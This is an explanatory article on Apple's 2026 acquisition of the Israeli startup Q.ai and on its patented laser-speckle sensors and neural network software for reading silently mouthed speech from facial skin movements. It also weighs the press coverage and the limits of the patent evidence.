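# Apple's purchase of Q.ai and its silent-speech technology

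## What Apple announced and what reporters learned

Q.ai is an Israeli startup that worked on silent speech, which is words that a person forms with the speech muscles but without audible sound, usually by mouthing them. Three engineers founded it in 2022, and it did not sell or publicly show anything for more than three years. On 29 January 2026 Apple confirmed that it had bought the company. Apple did not disclose the price, but the press put it at well over a billion dollars. Q.ai's patents describe optical sensors, built into headphones or glasses, that pick up tiny movements of the wearer's facial skin and turn them into words.

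### The day of the announcement

The news broke on a Thursday, a few hours before Apple reported its quarterly results. Apple confirmed the purchase to Reuters, and Nellis (2026), in *Apple acquires Israeli audio AI startup Q.ai*, published the confirmation with statements from both sides. The Financial Times' *Apple buys Israeli start-up Q.AI for close to $2bn* (2026) attributed its price to people familiar with the deal, and iDrop News' *Apple’s $2B Bet on Q.ai* credits the newspaper with reporting such details first. Bloomberg's *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026) appeared at 6:14 p.m. UTC, mid-morning in California, and already quoted the Financial Times on price. Reuters also reported a price, though it is unclear whether it did so before or after Bloomberg's story. Nellis gives about $1.6 billion, from Reuters' own source, while another version of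 the story, Reuters' *Apple acquires Israeli audio AI startup Q.ai*, carries the Financial Times figure.

Apple's call with analysts began at 2 p.m. Pacific time, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results* (2026). Nobody on the call mentioned Q.ai, the startup Apple had confirmed buying that same day. In the transcript Snell (2026) published in *This is Tim*, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, praises the AirPods Pro 3 and takes questions about memory prices and Apple's collaboration with Google on AI models.

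Apple said little publicly about the purchase. According to Nellis, Apple said Q.ai had worked on new uses of machine learning to help devices understand whispered speech and to improve audio in difficult surroundings. Johny Srouji, Apple's senior vice president of hardware technologies, praised the startup for finding "new and creative ways to use imaging and machine learning". Maizels, Q.ai's chief executive, spoke of "realizing the full potential of what we’ve created" and of bringing it to people everywhere. Ynetnews' *Apple acquires Israeli AI startup q.ai in second deal with PrimeSense founder* includes a longer version of that statement, which adds that the team had combined machine learning with physics.

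Apple did not say how it would use any of this, and its description does not mention silent speech. A whisper is audible, and a company could improve the recognition of whispers with better microphones and software alone. Srouji's "imaging" is the only word on the record that suggests something other than audio, since it would be an odd word to use about a company that dealt only in sound.

Reporters learned about the silent-speech technology from patent filings. Nellis cited a 2025 application for using "facial skin micromovements" to detect words a person mouths or speaks, and also to identify the person and estimate emotion, heart rate and breathing rate. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s new acquisition could solve my biggest AI problem* quotes a translated report from the Israeli site Geektime, which also read the filings. According to Geektime, they describe optical sensors, in some designs on a headset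 that examines the cheek and jaw, that would "apparently" let a wearer talk to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, with lip movements alone. Most retellings left out the word "apparently".

The evidence is even weaker for the products that reporters linked to the deal. Bloomberg suggested FaceTime, smart glasses and headsets, according to Osipov's (2026) summary of its story. CTech's *What made Q.ai worth $1.5 billion to Apple* went further and inferred from the purchase itself that Apple had validated the technology in depth and had drawn up a concrete plan for integrating it. That may well be right, since companies seldom spend that much without careful preparation, but the article cites no source for it.

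The claim that this was Apple's second-largest acquisition appears in *Making Technology Disappear*, a post by GV, Google's venture arm and an investor in Q.ai. The Financial Times attributed the claim to that post. Within about a day, other outlets presented the investor's claim as reporting. Globes' *Apple buys Israeli startup Q.ai* (2026) credited it to the newspaper's own sources, and The Shortcut's *Apple acquires Q.ai for $2 billion* credited it to Reuters.

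### The company

Q.ai, whose legal name is Q (Cue) Ltd., was based in Ramat Gan, next to Tel Aviv. Maizels had co-founded PrimeSense, the 3D-sensing company that Apple bought in 2013. Yonatan Wexler, the chief technology officer, came from OrCam, and Avi Barliya is an AI researcher. All three moved to Apple with the deal.

About 100 employees went with them. CTech's *Why Apple paid billions for a company with no revenue* predicted that they would join the hardware division under Srouji, which fits with the statement having come from him rather than a software executive. Globes' *Q.ai founders, employees share $1b from Apple exit*, citing the financial database PitchBook, gave a much larger headcount of 270 and a single funding round of $25 million. The lower headcount is more reliable because Reuters attributes it to the companies. The database's funding history also looks incomplete, since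 GV describes a seed round in 2022, which it led with the Israeli fund Aleph, and a Series A, usually a larger round, in 2023.

Kleiner Perkins, a long-established Silicon Valley venture firm, led the Series A, according to its partner Hamid (2026) in *Celebrating Q*. Aleph's Eden Shochat describes Spark Capital as co-leader. Other backers included Matter Venture Partners, Corner Ventures and Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family. CTech also lists Gradient Ventures, a Google fund for AI companies, so two investment arms of a leading Apple rival had money in Q.ai. CTech's *Apple acquires secretive Israeli AI startup Q.ai for $1.5 billion* reports that Q.ai raised $24.5 million in January 2023, and later estimates put its total funding at about $100 million.

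After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Israeli military drafted about 30% of Q.ai's staff, according to GV, and for months the team broke off weekly meetings to run to bomb shelters. Globes' *Q.ai* reports that the founders later tried to raise $200 million, but investors refused to put that much into a company without sales. The founders then hired an investment bank and looked for a buyer. Shochat, who sat on Q.ai's board, does not mention the failed round and presents the sale as a choice of reach over independence, which does not really conflict with Globes' account.

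### Speech without sound

Whether a device could read silent speech depends on what the body still does when a person speaks without using their voice. Speech begins in the brain, which activates muscles that move the breathing apparatus, the larynx and the articulators (chiefly the lips, tongue, jaw and soft palate). *An Introduction to Silent Paralinguistics* (Ren, Pistrosch and colleagues, 2025) describes this chain to list the places where a sensor can take measurements. The lungs supply a stream of air. In ordinary speech, the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate in that stream and produce a buzz, which the articulators shape into vowels and consonants.

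When a person whispers, the vocal folds do not vibrate. The air makes a hiss, which the mouth shapes much as it does in normal speech. A whisper is still sound, so a microphone close enough to the mouth can record it.

Mouthing also removes all or nearly all of the airflow, but the lips, tongue and jaw still go through roughly the motions of normal speech, as Thesis9's *How Do Tacit's Silent Speech Headphones Work?* (2026) explains of a rival headset. People articulate differently when they cannot hear themselves, and *Silent Speech Interfaces in the Era of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect a historical bottleneck for the field. A silent user's movements therefore differ somewhat from those used to train a recogniser on spoken sentences.

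Mouthing words also loses information. "Pat", "bat" and "mat" look almost identical on the lips, since they differ mostly in what the vocal folds do and whether air escapes through the nose. Human lip-readers use context to choose between such words. Recent systems do something similar with language models, which predict what words are likely to come next.

Inner speech, the voice in the head when someone reads or rehearses a sentence without moving, needs no airflow or visible motion. Some groups use electromyography (EMG), usually with electrodes on the skin, to look for faint electrical activity in the speech muscles during inner speech. An optical sensor aimed at the face is less suited to detecting inner speech because it has no movement to measure if no muscle shifts the skin.

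A silent speech interface turns silent speech into text, commands or a synthetic voice by measuring a stage of speech production that comes before the sound. Xu and colleagues classify these devices by the stage they measure: electrodes on or in the head record brain activity, EMG records muscle activity, and ultrasound, magnets, radar or cameras track the tongue, lips and other articulators. Much of the original motive was medical, because people who have lost the larynx to cancer can often still form words. Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much a sensor can observe and how willing people would be to wear it. Wires inside the mouth track the tongue to within a millimetre, but people wouldn't wear them in public. Q.ai chose a more wearable approach, which detects the tongue's movements only through their effects on the skin.

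Claims about how well these devices work are of two kinds that are easy to confuse. Some are about closed vocabularies, where the recogniser picks from a fixed list of words or commands, and others are about open vocabularies, where it has to handle any sentence. Recognition is far easier with a closed vocabulary. On a list of 20 equally likely commands, a blind guess is right one time in 20, and the designers can choose commands that look different on the face. An accuracy of 95% on such a list would be enough for skipping songs, but it would be very little evidence that the device could handle dictating a message.

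Open-vocabulary recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words the person said.

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a person says "turn the kitchen lights off at ten" and the system outputs "turn kitchen nights off at about ten", the system has dropped one word, replaced one and added one. That is three errors for seven spoken words, a word error rate of about 43%.

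A lower rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if the system inserts enough words. All errors count equally, so replacing "on" with "off" counts the same as dropping "the". The rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what kind of speech was tested. Supracite's *Meta’s glasses and the words you never say aloud* (2026), a draft analysis of a Meta patent filing on silent speech, points out that the filing covers silent articulation but quotes error rates for audible speech.

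### The "mind reading" label

Some coverage described the technology as mind reading. Landes used the label in the headline *Apple's $2 Billion 'Mind Reader'* and wrote that the technology interprets movements the face makes when a person thinks about speaking. Ynetnews' *The silent breakthrough* went from lip movements to control "possibly even through thought" in one sentence. The idea had appeared earlier, in Kleiner Perkins' 2023 investment memo. Hamid published an extract that describes a future "thought-based input device" that captures thoughts directly.

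But a memo like that is a pitch about where computing might go. The method in the patents, as Reuters and others reported it, starts from facial movements, and the application Nellis cited is about words that someone mouths or speaks. On this account, the person has to form the words, because a thought that never reaches the muscles produces no movement in the skin to detect.

CTech notes that some filings describe detecting an intention to speak before speech occurs. A system could do this without reading minds, because muscles start to work before any sound comes out. Xu and colleagues report that electrical activity in a muscle precedes movement by about 60 milliseconds. A system that detects a mouth getting ready to speak could therefore respond a fraction of a second sooner than a microphone, but only once the body has begun to act.

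### What there is to go on

Q.ai never demonstrated a product in public, and no outside group has published a test of one. Most of the people who did see something were investors. Hamid writes of a demo that "absolutely blows your mind". Shochat, quoted by Globes, recalls a messy early prototype that still had "signal", and says Apple will not yet let him describe what the company built later. Their accounts carry some weight because both men invested before there was a buyer, and Shochat first had a signal-processing specialist look at the design. However, neither man gives a vocabulary size, an error rate or a number of users.

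It is also unclear how finished the work was. Wexler wrote of turning a science-fiction concept "into a product" in three and a half years, whereas Globes describes a company sold in the middle of development. Job advertisements are a less biased source. SiliconANGLE's *Apple acquires AI startup Q.ai for reported $2B* (2026) cites postings on Q.ai's website for work on an electro-optical module, meant for a "mass-production-ready device" running its own version of Linux. The postings suggest that the hardware was well past the laboratory stage, though they may describe a device Q.ai still hoped to make.

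The rest of the evidence is indirect. It comes from university experiments on similar sensors, rival companies' products, leaks about Apple's plans, and what Apple did with earlier purchases, especially PrimeSense. The patents are by far the most detailed source on Q.ai's own technology. A patent application describes what its owner wants to protect, often in several variants, and the applicant does not have to show that any of them works well enough to sell.

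## What the patents say about sensing the face

Q.ai received its first US patent, number 11,908,478, on 20 February 2024. Patent Leaderboard's *Avi Barliya* says it covers determining speech from facial skin movements, with a housing that sits on the ear or goes with an earphone. At least 17 more US patents followed by June 2025, counting those listed in Trea's *Yonatan Wexler*. The company reused drawings and whole paragraphs across filings, so a figure that appears in several of them is still a single statement by the same few inventors. US patent 11,915,705, *Facial movements wake up wearable* (2024), granted a week after the first, explains in detail how the sensing works.

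### A laser beside the cheek

The basic device looks like a clip-on headphone. A clip goes over the ear, and a short arm holds an optical sensing head near the cheek, roughly where a headset would have its microphone. The head shines coherent light, whose waves keep a fixed phase relation as in a laser beam, onto the face. One or more beams form an array of small spots on different parts of the cheek, and a sensor in the same head records the light the skin reflects. Nothing on the arm touches the face. The head sits at least 5 mm from the skin and can be 2 cm or more away.

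The spots extend over at least 1 cm² of skin, and the inventors prefer 2 or even 4, because different muscles move different parts of the cheek. To cover that area from so close, the sensor needs a wide field of view, which they put at 60° or more. The device can choose the spots that carry the most useful signal instead of using them all, starting from a ranked list of places such as the chin, the middle of the jaw and the cheek above the mouth.

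One variant puts the sensing head on a glasses frame and adds electrodes at the nose and temples for EMG. Another fits everything into the stem of a wireless earbud, and the text gives AirPods as the example, almost three years before Apple bought the company. A third builds the sensor into a phone that the user holds near the face.

A later application, *Silent speech detection with audio feedback* (2025), describes the hardware in more detail. The light source is an infrared laser diode, and the sensor is a CMOS image sensor, the kind of chip found in phone cameras. In some versions, one earbud senses the skin while the other earbud or the charging case does the heavier computing. The inventors expect this to make the sensing earbud smaller and cooler, which suggests size and heat were constraints.

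### Why a tiny movement shows

Skin is very rough compared with a light wave, which is less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. When a laser lights a small patch of skin, the light from each point of the patch travels a slightly different distance to the sensor. Where the waves arrive in step they add up to a bright grain, and where they arrive out of step they cancel and leave a dark one. This grainy pattern is called speckle. The brightness at one point on the sensor is

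I = |a₁e^(iφ₁) + a₂e^(iφ₂) + … + aₙe^(iφₙ)|²

Each a is the strength of the light from one point on the skin, and each φ is its phase, or how far through its cycle the wave is when it arrives. If one path grows by a length Δ, the phase of that wave changes by 2πΔ/λ, where λ is the wavelength. Adding half a wavelength to the path turns a crest into a trough. For a common green laser, half a wavelength is 266 nanometres, about a 300th of the width of a human hair.

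If the whole patch moved straight towards the sensor, all the paths would shorten by nearly the same amount and the pattern would hardly change. A tilt has a much larger effect, because it lengthens some paths and shortens others. When the skin tilts by a small angle α, the reflected light turns by about 2α, so on a bare sensor at distance z the pattern slides by 2αz. The grains themselves are about λz/D wide, where D is the width of the lit spot. Setting the two equal gives the tilt that moves the pattern by one whole grain:

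α ≈ λ / 2D

The tilt needed to shift the pattern by one grain doesn't depend on the distance. With green light and a spot 1 mm wide, it is about 0.015°, which raises one edge of the spot by the same 266 nanometres. The pattern also responds to sideways movement, but less strongly. At a distance of 1 cm, the grains would be about 5 micrometres wide, and the skin would have to slide about that far to shift the pattern by one grain.

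Engineers knew about this effect long before Q.ai. Laser Focus World's *Laser-Speckle Imaging* describes researchers who recovered sound from speckle with a green laser and a camera. They tested the setup on a loudspeaker and a person's throat, and then outdoors. They deliberately defocused the lens so that a tilt shifted the pattern instead of scrambling it, and measured the shift from frame to frame. Q.ai's sensor also uses a lens, so its actual sensitivity depends on the focus as well as on the simple formula above.

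This sensitivity is also a problem, because other things besides speech move the skin. *Detection of Silent Speech*, Q.ai's European patent (Maizels, Barliya and colleagues, 2026), notes that others had already used speckle to measure blood pulse pressure and other vital signs. Chewing and smiling would also disturb the pattern, as would a clip that shifts on the ear when the wearer walks, because the laser and sensor would then move relative to the skin.

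The patents contain partial solutions. Measuring several spots should help software distinguish a jolt to the clip from a mouthed word, because a jolt should affect all the spots in a similar way, while a word moves some parts of the cheek more than others. During calibration, the wearer speaks aloud and the device compares the skin signal with sound from a microphone. It may then prompt the wearer to move the sensing head into a better position. But the patents include no test results from people who were walking or eating.

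### Waking up

A laser and a fast camera running at full speed would quickly drain an earbud-sized battery. *Facial movements wake up wearable* describes a device that saves power by idling at a low frame rate, such as 20 frames a second, while it checks the images for facial movement that looks like the start of speech. When it detects such movement, it raises the rate to between 100 and 200 frames a second and records speckle in enough detail for neural networks to turn it into words.

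The inventors list several possible triggers, including a blink, a slightly open mouth and a preset sequence of tongue movements. A button, a proximity sensor or a phone app would also work. The main claim is narrower, because its trigger must come from movement in the lit part of the cheek. A further claim covers a trigger that indicates an intention to speak before any speech occurs.

Detecting the lips parting before speech would gain the device some time. At 20 frames a second, the images are 50 milliseconds apart, so the wearer could otherwise be well into the first consonant before the device detects a change. However, people blink and open their mouths all day without speaking, and a device that woke each time would lose much of the saving from idling. When idle, the device takes a fifth to a tenth as many images as in active use, but the patent gives no figures for battery life or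 for how often the device would wake by mistake.

### From an image to one number

In the patent's worked example, a camera takes 1.5-megapixel images at 500 frames a second. For a green laser in daylight, each exposure lasts around 1/4000 of a second, which is so short that ordinary light from the skin barely registers and the image stays black except where the laser lands.

Most of the image is therefore useless, and the software discards it. It finds the laser spot and crops the image to about 18,000 pixels around it. It then keeps only the centre of the spot, about 2,000 pixels, or a third of the radius. It removes noise with a brightness threshold and computes a single measure for the frame, such as the average brightness of those pixels. Over successive frames, these values form a line that rises and falls as the skin moves.

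| Stage | Values per frame | Values per second at 500 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 1,500,000 | 750 million |
| Crop around one laser spot | 18,000 | 9 million |
| Centre of the spot | 2,000 | 1 million |
| Average brightness | 1 | 500 |

At one byte per pixel, the full images would amount to 6 gigabits a second, thousands of times more than an ordinary Bluetooth link can carry. The finished signal for one spot needs only a few kilobits a second. The patent gives six example spots on the face, and tracking all six would produce just 3,000 numbers a second. The inventors suggest reducing the images to these signals in or right beside the camera chip, so that the full images never have to travel through the rest of the device. Without such a step, it's hard to see how the method could fit in an earbud.

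But an average is a crude summary of a speckle pattern. If the pattern slides a little, some bright grains leave the centre of the spot while others enter it, and the average barely changes. Even when the pattern changes completely, the average over N independent grains typically varies by only about 1/√N of its value, which is 5% for 400 grains. The inventors mention other measures, such as detecting specific patterns, and a real device may well use one that captures more detail. The worked example shows that the data can be made small, but it includes no results showing that 500 averages a second are enough to tell one word from another.

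This procedure is also quite different from lip-reading with a camera. In the worked example, the camera takes no usable picture of the face. The skin comes out black and the lips need not be in view. UploadVR's *Apple Acquired "Silent Speech" Startup Q.ai* made the procedure sound like lip-reading when it described a computer vision approach with "cameras pointed at your jaw". That description has some basis, since the sensor is a camera chip, but Privacy Guides' *Apple Acquires Q.ai Startup for "Silent" Voice Input* (2026) was closer when it described a device that shines infrared light at the face.

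An ordinary camera needs enough light and a view of the mouth, whereas this device supplies its own light and can sense the cheek from the side. The speckle method also needs a laser, so adding a camera to an earbud would not be enough.

### Figures that do not match

*Facial movements wake up wearable* gives contradictory frame rates. The description of the wake-up method and one of the claims both give 100 to 200 frames a second for active use. The summary in Trea's copy gives a rate generally below 200, whatever kind of signal the device samples, and 60 to 140 for one version. But the worked example runs at 500 frames a second.

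The choice of frame rate matters because a camera can only follow vibrations up to half that rate. At 500 frames a second the limit is 250 hertz, which includes the pitch of most adult voices. At 100 frames a second it is 50 hertz, which is too low for the voice but ample for the lips and jaw, which move only a few times a second. Since the vocal folds don't vibrate in silent speech, the lower rates make sense for a battery-powered device.

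Slower frame rates fit badly with the rest of the software. The patent describes cutting the signal into windows of 27 milliseconds and applying a 16-point Fourier transform, a standard way of splitting a signal into its frequencies. At 500 frames a second, each window would hold 13 or 14 samples, close to the transform's 16. At 100 frames a second, it would hold two or three. The inventors seem to have written this passage with a fast sensor in mind, and a slower product would need different processing.

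The laser's colour also differs, since the exposure figure is for a green laser and the 2025 application suggests infrared. Green dots on the cheek would be visible to people nearby, a drawback in a device for private speech. The green laser and the 500-frame camera may belong to a laboratory setup, while the infrared diode and lower frame rates may be meant for a planned product. That would explain most of the contradictions, but Q.ai never confirmed it.

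A third mismatch is in the field of view. The inventors ask for at least 60°, but in the earbud version they put the sensor slightly further from the skin and call its viewing angle "typically narrow". A sensor that faces the skin from 5 mm away with a 60° view covers only about a quarter of a square centimetre, so the three minimum figures cannot all hold for a device that points straight at the cheek. With the same view, it would have to be about 1 cm away to cover 1 cm², and 2 cm away to cover 4 cm². From 3 cm, a view of only 21° would cover 1 cm².

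So a narrow view doesn't necessarily rule out an earbud. The angle is probably the harder problem, since an earbud's stem lies close to the face and a sensor in it would point along the cheek instead of straight at it. *Silent speech detection with audio feedback* briefly explains that rough skin scatters light in many directions, so the sensor can detect speckle even from a steep angle, but it doesn't give the loss in signal strength.

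### Broad claims in America, narrower ones in Europe

Only a patent's claims define what its owner can stop others from doing. The claims in *Facial movements wake up wearable* require coherent light but mention speckle only in dependent claims, which add conditions to a main claim. The same is true of *Speech Transcription from Facial Skin Movements* (2023) as Q.ai filed it. A rival that used a laser to read words from the face could infringe main claims like these even if its software analysed something other than speckle.

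The abstracts of later US filings describe a broader range of light sources. In several reproduced on Justia's page *Patents Assigned to Q (CUE) LTD*, including *Interpreting Facial Skin Movements from Light Reflections* (Wexler, 2025), the light source may be coherent or non-coherent. The abstract of a granted earbud patent, number 12,216,750, mentions only "a light source". An ordinary LED, which is non-coherent, wouldn't produce the strong speckle that the worked example depends on, so a device using one would have to detect skin movement in some other way. However, an abstract does not set the legal scope of a patent, and the claims may be narrower.

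The European patent, EP 4381475 B1, came out on 13 May 2026, almost four years after the application and more than three months after Apple confirmed the purchase. Both main claims require coherent light and a sensed speckle pattern. One covers a device with a bracket that fits the ear, while the other covers a method and doesn't mention a bracket, so it could also apply to a phone. The 5 mm distance, 1 cm² area and 60° field of view appear only in dependent claims, so a rival could not avoid the main claims just by using a narrower view.

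Both main claims contain the phrase "characterized in that". In European patents, features already known from earlier work usually come before this phrase and new ones come after it. In the device claim, the part before the phrase describes an optical sensor on the ear that detects light reflected from the face and generates speech. In the method claim, that part covers sensing skin movement without contact while a person mouths words. The laser and the speckle come after the phrase. If the claims follow the usual practice, the patent protects only one way of reading silent speech with light.

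The earlier work that Maizels and colleagues cite includes an application that matches Apple's *Wearable Voice-Induced Vibration Or Silent Gesture Sensor*, in which a laser sensor reads commands from the way skin deforms, and an electrode system that matches MIT's *Wearable Non-Invasive Silent Speech Interface*. Rivals have nine months from the European grant, until mid-February 2027, to file an opposition, so the European claims may still change.

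### What a patent can prove

The patents are good evidence that Q.ai's inventors had worked out a method in some detail by May 2022, when they applied for the European one. They also show that patent examiners on two continents accepted at least some of the claims as new and not obvious. But examiners judge documents, and don't normally build the device or ask for a working model. The description has to enable a skilled engineer to carry out the invention, which is a much lower standard than working accurately for a whole day on thousands of different faces.

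US patent rules allow inventors to include examples they have never tried, as long as they don't present them as completed work. But some details in Q.ai's patent texts sound like they came from real experiments. The inventors write that they found an exposure of 1/4000 of a second suitable, whereas an invented figure would more likely have been 1/1000. They also rank places on the face by how much each helps lower the word error rate, which they could hardly do properly without measuring it.

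The inventors state that it is possible "to reconstruct reliably the actual sequence of words", but the patent doesn't include error rates. They also don't give a battery life or describe a finished product that anyone wore outside a laboratory. Q.ai kept nearly everything secret, so it may have had good results that it didn't publish. But the patents are equally consistent with a prototype that worked well only for its inventors.

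### Who owns the patents now

There is no confirmed record that these patents were transferred to Apple. Patent Leaderboard lists Barliya's 12 patents under Q (Cue), but the latest dates from June 2025, seven months before Apple confirmed the purchase. Even an up-to-date listing under that name would be weak evidence of who controls them, because patents can stay in the name of an acquired company after the buyer takes ownership of it.

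A possible sign of change came in November 2026, when Nebula's *Apple and Nike* included silent facial communication in a roundup of new patents from large technology companies. Nebula's *Apple patents silent communication via facial muscle movements* identifies the patent as US 12,810,865, granted to Apple for a wearable that recognises words from tiny movements in the facial muscles. The technology is very close to Q.ai's, but nobody has confirmed that the patent began as one of the startup's applications.

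## What the patents say about turning movement into words

*Facial movements wake up wearable* also describes software that could turn the signals from the laser spots into words, in enough detail for an engineer to copy most of it. The inventors offer this software as an example, and the patent's main claims don't require it, so a later product could use something quite different and still be covered.

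### Fourteen numbers for every frame

The software splits each signal into a slow part, x_low, and a fast part, x_high. Movements such as the opening of the jaw end up mainly in the slow part, while the fast part holds quicker tremors, including any vibration from the voice. The software then cuts the signal into frames of 27 milliseconds and starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds. Neighbouring frames overlap, so each moment of the signal falls into two or three of them. For every frame, the software calculates five features directly from the two parts:

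| Calculation | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Average of x_low squared | The strength of slow movement |
| Average of x_low | The general level of the signal |
| Average of x_high squared | The strength of fast movement, with extra weight on peaks |
| Average size of x_high, ignoring its sign | The strength of fast movement, without the extra weight |
| Zero-crossing rate of x_high | How often the fast part changes sign, a rough guide to its pitch |

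Another nine features come from a 16-point Fourier transform, which measures how strong the signal is at nine evenly spaced frequencies from zero to half the sampling rate. The software then rescales all 14 features to the same average and spread so that those with large values don't outweigh the rest.

One second of signal from one spot holds 98 frames, because the last full frame starts at 970 milliseconds. With 14 features per frame, that makes 1,372 numbers. At the patent's example rate of 500 images a second, the same second of signal began as 500 brightness readings. The calculation nearly triples the amount of data without adding information, but it puts the signal into a form that a fairly small neural network can learn from.

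The features for the six example spots on the face total 8,232 numbers a second. In one version, the earpiece calculates these features and sends them to a phone, which runs the network. At two bytes per number, the radio link would have to carry about 130 kilobits a second. Bluetooth can carry that much, although sending the plain readings would require less data.

### Picking from a list or writing a sentence

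The patent describes two networks. A classification network chooses one word or phrase from a closed vocabulary, such as a set of commands. A sequence-to-sequence network produces a sentence piece by piece, which dictation requires.

Both networks begin with the same encoder, which turns the features into a more abstract summary of the face's movements. Its convolution layers detect short patterns across neighbouring frames and shorten the sequence. The inventors write that the model may use around a hundred of these layers, which would be a lot for something meant to run on a phone or an earpiece.

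The output goes to three layers of a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next. The network uses long short-term memory (LSTM) cells, which can keep a detail for many steps. Each layer is bidirectional, meaning that one half reads the signal forwards and the other half backwards. This helps because the mouth prepares for later sounds while still making earlier ones. But the backward half can't start until the last frame has arrived.

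When the vocabulary is a fixed list, one more layer turns the encoder's output into a probability for each item. To write sentences, the system passes the encoder's final state to a decoder, another recurrent network, which produces one word or smaller unit at a time. At each step the decoder also receives the previous word, encoded as 150 numbers. A five-second sentence fills nearly 500 frames, and the decoder works from a single summary of them all. The patent doesn't mention attention, a technique that lets a decoder use individual parts of the input and was already standard in speech recognition by 2022.

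A network whose output units are whole words can write sentences, but it isn't open-vocabulary, because it can only use words from its dictionary. The patent also allows for letters and phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. With those, a network could in principle spell out a surname that wasn't in its training data.

Training the sentence network means finding the weights θ that give the largest value of

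Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y*₁ … y*ᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the sequence of features, yᵢ is the word at position i, and y*₁ … y*ᵢ₋₁ are the correct words before it. P is the probability that the network assigns to the correct word, given the movement and the earlier words. The sum runs over the whole sentence.

Suppose someone mouths "call my sister" and the network gives the three correct words probabilities of 80%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying them gives the full sentence a probability of 36%. Adding the probabilities' logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, but easier for a computer to handle. Under this formula, the same improvement counts for more on words the network finds harder. Raising the middle word from 50% to 60% would lift the sentence to about 43%, while raising the last word from 90% to 100% would lift it only to 40%.

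The decoder always receives the correct previous word during training, but in use it has only its own previous guess, so one mistake can lead to another.

### Thousands of hours, and no error rate

The inventors write that they gathered at least several thousand examples for the closed-vocabulary task and several thousand hours of recordings for transcription. They describe the speakers as varying widely in age, gender, ethnicity and physical disability.

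A few thousand examples isn't many, since fifty people repeating 20 commands five times each would produce 5,000. Several thousand hours is much more, because a hundred volunteers would have to record for 30 hours each to reach 3,000. The US patent continues an international application filed on 12 July 2022, so the figure presumably dates from Q.ai's first year, when the company was still funded by seed money. Q.ai could have collected that many hours by then, but doing so would have taken a huge effort.

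It's unclear whether the inventors had already collected the recordings. They describe the hours in the past tense, which suggests they had, but elsewhere they write that thousands of examples "should typically be gathered". They also don't give the share of silent recordings. If most of the hours were of people talking aloud, they would be less useful for silent speech.

The software also makes altered copies of each recording to get more training data. It sets the signal to zero at random moments, filters out random bands of frequencies, cuts off peaks, adds random noise, or slightly speeds up or slows down the signal. These changes imitate problems a real device would have, such as lost images, an overloaded sensor or a wearer who speaks quickly. But every copy still comes from the same face as the original, and none of the changes imitates the sensing head slipping down the cheek.

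The inventors then divide the data into one set for training, another for tuning, and a third for a final test. Such a test would normally produce an error rate, but neither the patent nor the later filing, *Silent speech detection with audio feedback*, gives one. The patent also doesn't say whether the test set included people who were not in the training set. If it didn't, even a good score would reveal little about how well the device would work for a new customer.

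### A recipe from electrodes

Most of this method had already appeared in EMG research. In *Digital Voicing of Silent Speech*, Gaddy and Klein (2020) used eight electrodes on the face and neck to turn mouthed sentences into synthetic speech. Their frames were also 27 milliseconds long and 10 milliseconds apart. They calculated the same five features, which they credited to EMG research from 2006, and added nine values from a 16-point Fourier transform. Their network also had three bidirectional LSTM layers, but it predicted sound rather than text.

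The places on the face also match. The patent's examples are the cheek above the mouth, the chin, the mid-jaw, the cheek below the mouth, the high cheek and the back of the cheek. Six of Gaddy and Klein's eight electrodes were in essentially those positions, and their table lists them in the same order. The other two were under the chin and on the throat, which would be hard to observe with a sensor beside the cheek.

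All this is unlikely to be chance. The patent doesn't cite the paper, and the only article in its reference list is a 2021 piece on EMG from a journal of Royal St. George's College, a school in Toronto. Starting from a published method is legitimate, especially in a passage that only gives an example, but it makes the patent weaker evidence of Q.ai's own experiments. The inventors' claim to rank places on the face by their effect on word error rate looked like a sign of real measurements, but the example list may simply follow someone else's electrode placement.

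The EMG origin would also explain why the software suits the camera so badly. Gaddy and Klein took 1,000 readings a second, so each of their frames held 27 readings, more than enough for a 16-point transform. They separated slow from fast movement at 134 hertz. A camera running at 200 images a second can't follow anything faster than 100 hertz. The patent doesn't give a cutoff, but with Gaddy and Klein's, the fast part would be empty and three of the five features in the table would be useless.

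By the time Q.ai filed the application, the Berkeley researchers had replaced their hand-made features with convolution layers that learn directly from the electrode signals (Gaddy and Klein, 2021, *An Improved Model for Voicing Silent Speech*). They had also replaced the LSTMs with a Transformer, which uses attention to relate any two moments within its reach without passing a memory through every step between them. When they restored either of the older parts, the word error rate rose by three to four percentage points.

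Training the network on a second task, naming the phoneme in each frame, made a bigger difference. Removing that task raised the error rate by more than nine points. Q.ai's patent allows phonemes as an output but doesn't describe using them for a second training task.

Since then, large language models have come to do much of the decoding. Xu and colleagues report that systems increasingly pair a small version of Meta's Llama language model with a Conformer, an encoder that combines convolution and attention. The versions they mention have one or three billion weights, a size chosen partly so that the model can run on a mobile device.

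In *PhonoBridge*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use one network to turn EMG signals into phonemes and a language model to turn the phonemes into a sentence. They train the language model on ordinary text converted into phonemes, adding the kinds of mistakes that the first network tends to make so that it is prepared for real input. Training on text eases the field's severe shortage of EMG recordings. The dataset that Gaddy and Klein released contains 18.6 hours from a single speaker, only 3.6 of them silent, and it was still the standard EMG benchmark in October 2026, according to *Synthesizing Ultrasonic Echo Profiles from Text for Open-Vocabulary Silent Speech Recognition* (2026).

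If Q.ai really had several thousand hours of recordings, they may have been worth more than the network in the patent. The company could replace an old network in months, but to build a similar collection, rivals would have to recruit people and record them with the right sensor. Q.ai's engineers had probably changed their software well before 2026, but they haven't published how.

### Help from the wearer's voice and the conversation

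The patent lists three ways to improve accuracy, and the first is to learn from the wearer's normal speech. While the wearer talks aloud, ordinary speech recognition turns the sound into text, which provides the correct answers for adjusting the network's weights and the placement of the laser beams. An everyday phone call could supply thousands of labelled words without any effort from the wearer. For people with speech disorders, the inventors suggest starting from a network trained on other people.

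The inventors expect a new device to be ready within minutes because it starts from a network trained on many people and needs only fine adjustment. That is plausible for commands, since Xu and colleagues describe LipLearner, a system that learned a user's personal commands from as little as six minutes of data. Dictation covers far more words and sounds, so a few minutes may not be enough.

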